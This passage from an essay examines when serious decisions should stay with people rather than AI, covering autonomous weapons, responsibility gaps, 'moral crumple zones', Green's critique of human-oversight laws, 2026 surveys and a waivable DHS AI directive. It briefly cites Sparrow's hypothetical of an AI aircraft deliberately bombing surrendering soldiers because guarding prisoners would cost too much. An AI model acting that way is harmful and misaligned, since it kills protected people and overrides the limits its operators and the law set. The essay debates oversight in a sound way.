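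A civilian near the battlefield may not care about this difference. If soldiers would mistakenly kill five people in her town and machines would kill two, she has good reason to prefer the machines. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that people are owed more than safety. A court that convicted defendants without hearing them would wrong them even if its verdicts were unusually accurate.

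That reply works better for sentencing than for a strike. A court uses a sentence partly to tell an offender that he did wrong, and a risk score can't express blame. But a cruise missile often kills people whom nobody has considered as individuals. People approved the strike at Minab, but their approval showed the children no respect if they didn't know the building was a school.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who favours banning autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and respect* that the case against them based on respect is weaker if the robot is only a means by which officers kill, rather than the killer itself. He thinks whether its use is disrespectful then depends largely on convention, as with the treatment of dead bodies, but he believes this is still enough to justify a ban. A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the moral difference between autonomous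 weapons and accepted ones illusory. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the claim that these weapons are wrong because they can't act for the right reasons.

### Responsibility

When a person makes a bad decision, the people it harms can ask her why and hold her to account. The maker or operator of a machine normally answers for what it does, but Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that neither can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does, because neither can predict how it will behave. Society would then have to give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

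Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers whom to hold responsible:

- The programmers may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't foresee every choice of a system that learns.
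- The commander accepted a risk, as she would with artillery that may land off target, but she has less control the more the weapon chooses for itself.
- Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who can make choices but are too young to bear full blame for them. An army could declare the commander responsible, but Sparrow thinks this would sometimes punish her for things she couldn't control. Leaving nobody responsible would wrong the dead and their families, who are entitled to know who made the decision and why.

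The law can still assign liability. A state can make manufacturers pay for harm even if they weren't negligent, and it can punish an officer who recklessly uses a weapon she can't predict. But a family can be compensated without learning who decided that their son should die. Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that respect doesn't require an individual to be responsible for every death in war, and that the crucial question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly.

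Liability is probably enough for most business decisions. An applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses needs the loan or compensation more than someone to blame. Killing and imprisonment are harder cases, but even there, requiring a person's approval doesn't necessarily make anyone responsible for a mistake. Sparrow notes that a fighter pilot may fire at an icon because a computer has labelled it hostile. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. The responsibility argument therefore supports giving the person who approves an attack independent information about the target.

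### Blame for the nearest person

A person whose role is to take responsibility may also take blame that belongs elsewhere. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe. The *Los Angeles Times*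 nevertheless blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a similar response in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who used it, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

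Operators can still be at fault. Elish accepts that the plant workers' actions helped cause the accident, and the Detroit detective could have investigated further. But the person who made the last mistake may have had less power to prevent the harm than those who bought or designed the system. If a court gave a judge two minutes to check each sentence an algorithm produced, she could be blamed for a bad one even though she had little chance to prevent it. Her review would then make responsibility look clearer than it was.

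### A chance to be heard

A person affected by a serious decision should be able to argue their case to someone who can act on it. According to In-Mind, some studies suggest that people think a human is easier to communicate with, and perhaps to persuade, than a machine. But if the human reviewer cannot change the result, people will overestimate their chance of contesting it.

Listening to people can make predictions about them worse, as interviews seemed to do for the clinicians in Grove's comparison. A charming prisoner who is likely to reoffend might likewise sway a parole board.

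Still, a hearing can do more than improve a prediction. A prisoner may point out that his file contains another man's conviction, which would make his score wrong even if the algorithm is accurate on average. He may also ask to be released early because his mother is dying. That has little to do with his risk of reoffending, and someone has to decide how much it should count. A language model could read his argument, but he also needs someone with the authority to make an exception and the duty to explain a refusal.

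Green doubts that an appeal after the decision is enough, because people the decision has already harmed must do the work of appealing, and a remedy can take a long time. People also can't object to an AI system's role if they don't know about it. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, at least eight in ten US adults wanted their healthcare provider to tell them when AI helps with tasks such as analysing scans or diagnosing conditions.

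Whether an appeal is enough depends mainly on what it can still change. A bank can reverse a loan refusal within days, so a quick appeal to an officer with the authority to do so may be enough. A prisoner who wins an appeal after six months has already spent those months in prison, which is a good reason to hear him before sentencing. In emergency triage, a patient may need someone to reconsider within minutes. A person killed in a strike can't appeal and usually can't be heard beforehand, so others have to look for reasons not to attack.

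### Power and skill

A society that hands over many decisions to machines may find it hard to take them back. There is less evidence for this than for individual reviewers losing skill, and the case rests mostly on reasoning. Suppose a hospital network lets an AI system triage every patient, and 10% of its experienced triage nurses leave each year. About 35% of the original nurses remain after ten years, and about 12% after 20. If the system fails then, the network can't simply go back to having nurses triage every patient.

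Societies have given up many skills, such as navigating by the stars, without much regret. Losing a skill matters more if people would need it suddenly and would take years to relearn it. The network could maintain its nurses' triage skills by having them triage 5% of patients without the system. If the nurses made mistakes with 4% of patients and the system with 2%, this would add one mistake per 1,000 patients overall. That may be acceptable for keeping nurses ready to take over, but all the added risk would fall on the patients in the 5%.

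Competition can also make delegation hard to reverse. Sparrow expects that once one country's weapons can fight without human approval, others will have a strong incentive to follow, because waiting for approval would put them at a disadvantage. He therefore thinks requiring approval would avoid the responsibility problem only in the short to medium term. A ban by one country might not last long, which is an argument for an international agreement.

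Delegating decisions to machines also concentrates power. A government that wants to jail its critics needs police officers, prosecutors and judges to cooperate, and some may refuse. If software makes those decisions, the government may need only the few people who control the software. But officials often carry out unjust orders and add prejudices of their own. Green cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Human discretion is therefore an unreliable protection for the people who most need it, although removing it entirely would make the courts easier to take over.

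### When requiring oversight makes things worse

Even if people should keep some decisions, a law requiring human oversight may not protect anyone. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of which were proposed or enacted laws. He concludes that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. Agencies can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than people, then answer criticism by saying that a person checks it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise but also called it just a "second opinion".

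In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, at sentencing, provided that they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that is never allowed to change any.

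He proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. An agency would first explain in a written report why the algorithm is suitable. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can, from experiments first with ordinary people and then with the staff who would do the job. The public would review the report, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until the report was approved. The agency would then continue to monitor how staff used the system.

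In this scheme, how much discretion a decision needs matters as much as accuracy. A trustworthy algorithm could apply fixed rules with little human involvement. People would make all or most of any decision that involves weighing conflicting aims, such as sentencing, even if the algorithm were trustworthy. Green would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition, arguing that even perfect oversight would only make an unjust system harder to criticise.

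Green's proposal holds algorithms to a much higher standard than the people already making the decisions. The New York judges whom Kleinberg and colleagues studied never had to prove that they could predict who would miss court. If an algorithm would do better, each year spent gathering evidence and seeking approval keeps some defendants in jail who could have been released. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm does not mean keeping the status quo, because other reforms are possible. It would still be fairer to hold the current human decisions to the same standard. His central demand seems right, though, because an agency can't assume that its own reviewers will help.

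### What the public wants

Three American surveys from 2026 found little support for leaving serious decisions to AI. YouGov (2026) asked about trust in AI to make ethical decisions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about medical scans and military targets. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked who should make the final decision in five areas.

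| Survey | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 1,099 adult citizens, 31 March–2 April | How much do you trust AI to "make ethical decisions"? | 5% a great deal, 18% a fair amount, 28% not much, 36% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March | What would you rely on if AI were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans? | 81% both, 14% a human only, 3% AI only |
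| Quinnipiac University | The same adults | Do you support the military using AI to select targets? | 51% oppose, 36% support |
| Rutgers | 5,154 adults, 5 July–1 August | May AI make the final call, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority? | Under 10% would allow it |

The Quinnipiac and Rutgers questions are paraphrased here. Quinnipiac phoned randomly chosen people, while Rutgers used a non-random online sample and adjusted it to match the population. In the Rutgers survey, 45% to 54% of respondents opposed any use of AI for each of the five decisions.

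The scan question comes closest to testing whether people want a human involved even if that reduces accuracy, but it doesn't quite do so. People may have chosen "both" because they assumed, often wrongly, that a doctor and an AI together would be more accurate than either alone. Researchers could test this more clearly by telling people that adding the doctor leads to more missed tumours, then asking whether they still want one. The 14% who wanted only a human may have chosen on principle, or may not have believed the proof.

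Public opinion is a good reason to tell patients how a hospital uses AI and to let them ask for a doctor, but a weaker reason to add a reviewer to every case, because a reviewer could satisfy patients without making them safer. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, and notes that even a purely symbolic role can make the process feel more familiar.

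### A rule that officials can waive

Some governments already reserve certain decisions for people. The US Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), revised its AI directive in a version that took effect in September 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the new version keeps a ban on relying solely on AI output to arrest or search someone, seize property, impose a civil penalty or deny a government benefit. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the ban does not specify how much a person must do before the AI is no longer the sole basis for a decision.

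The revision also changed when the department requires human oversight. The earlier version required it for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final agency decisions. The new version requires it for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. An office could try to avoid the requirement by arguing that an AI score was only one factor among many.

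The department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI". The officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons, and the waiver must comply with law, regulation and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that a rule that provides for its own waiver is not a rule. He objects that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

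The officer can waive the directive's ban where the law doesn't already require a human decision, which is where the ban matters most. Existing legal limits on arrests and searches still apply. An emergency might justify a waiver, but the department could make each one expire after 30 days unless its privacy and civil rights offices agreed to renew it. The department could also publish its reasons whenever secrecy wasn't essential.
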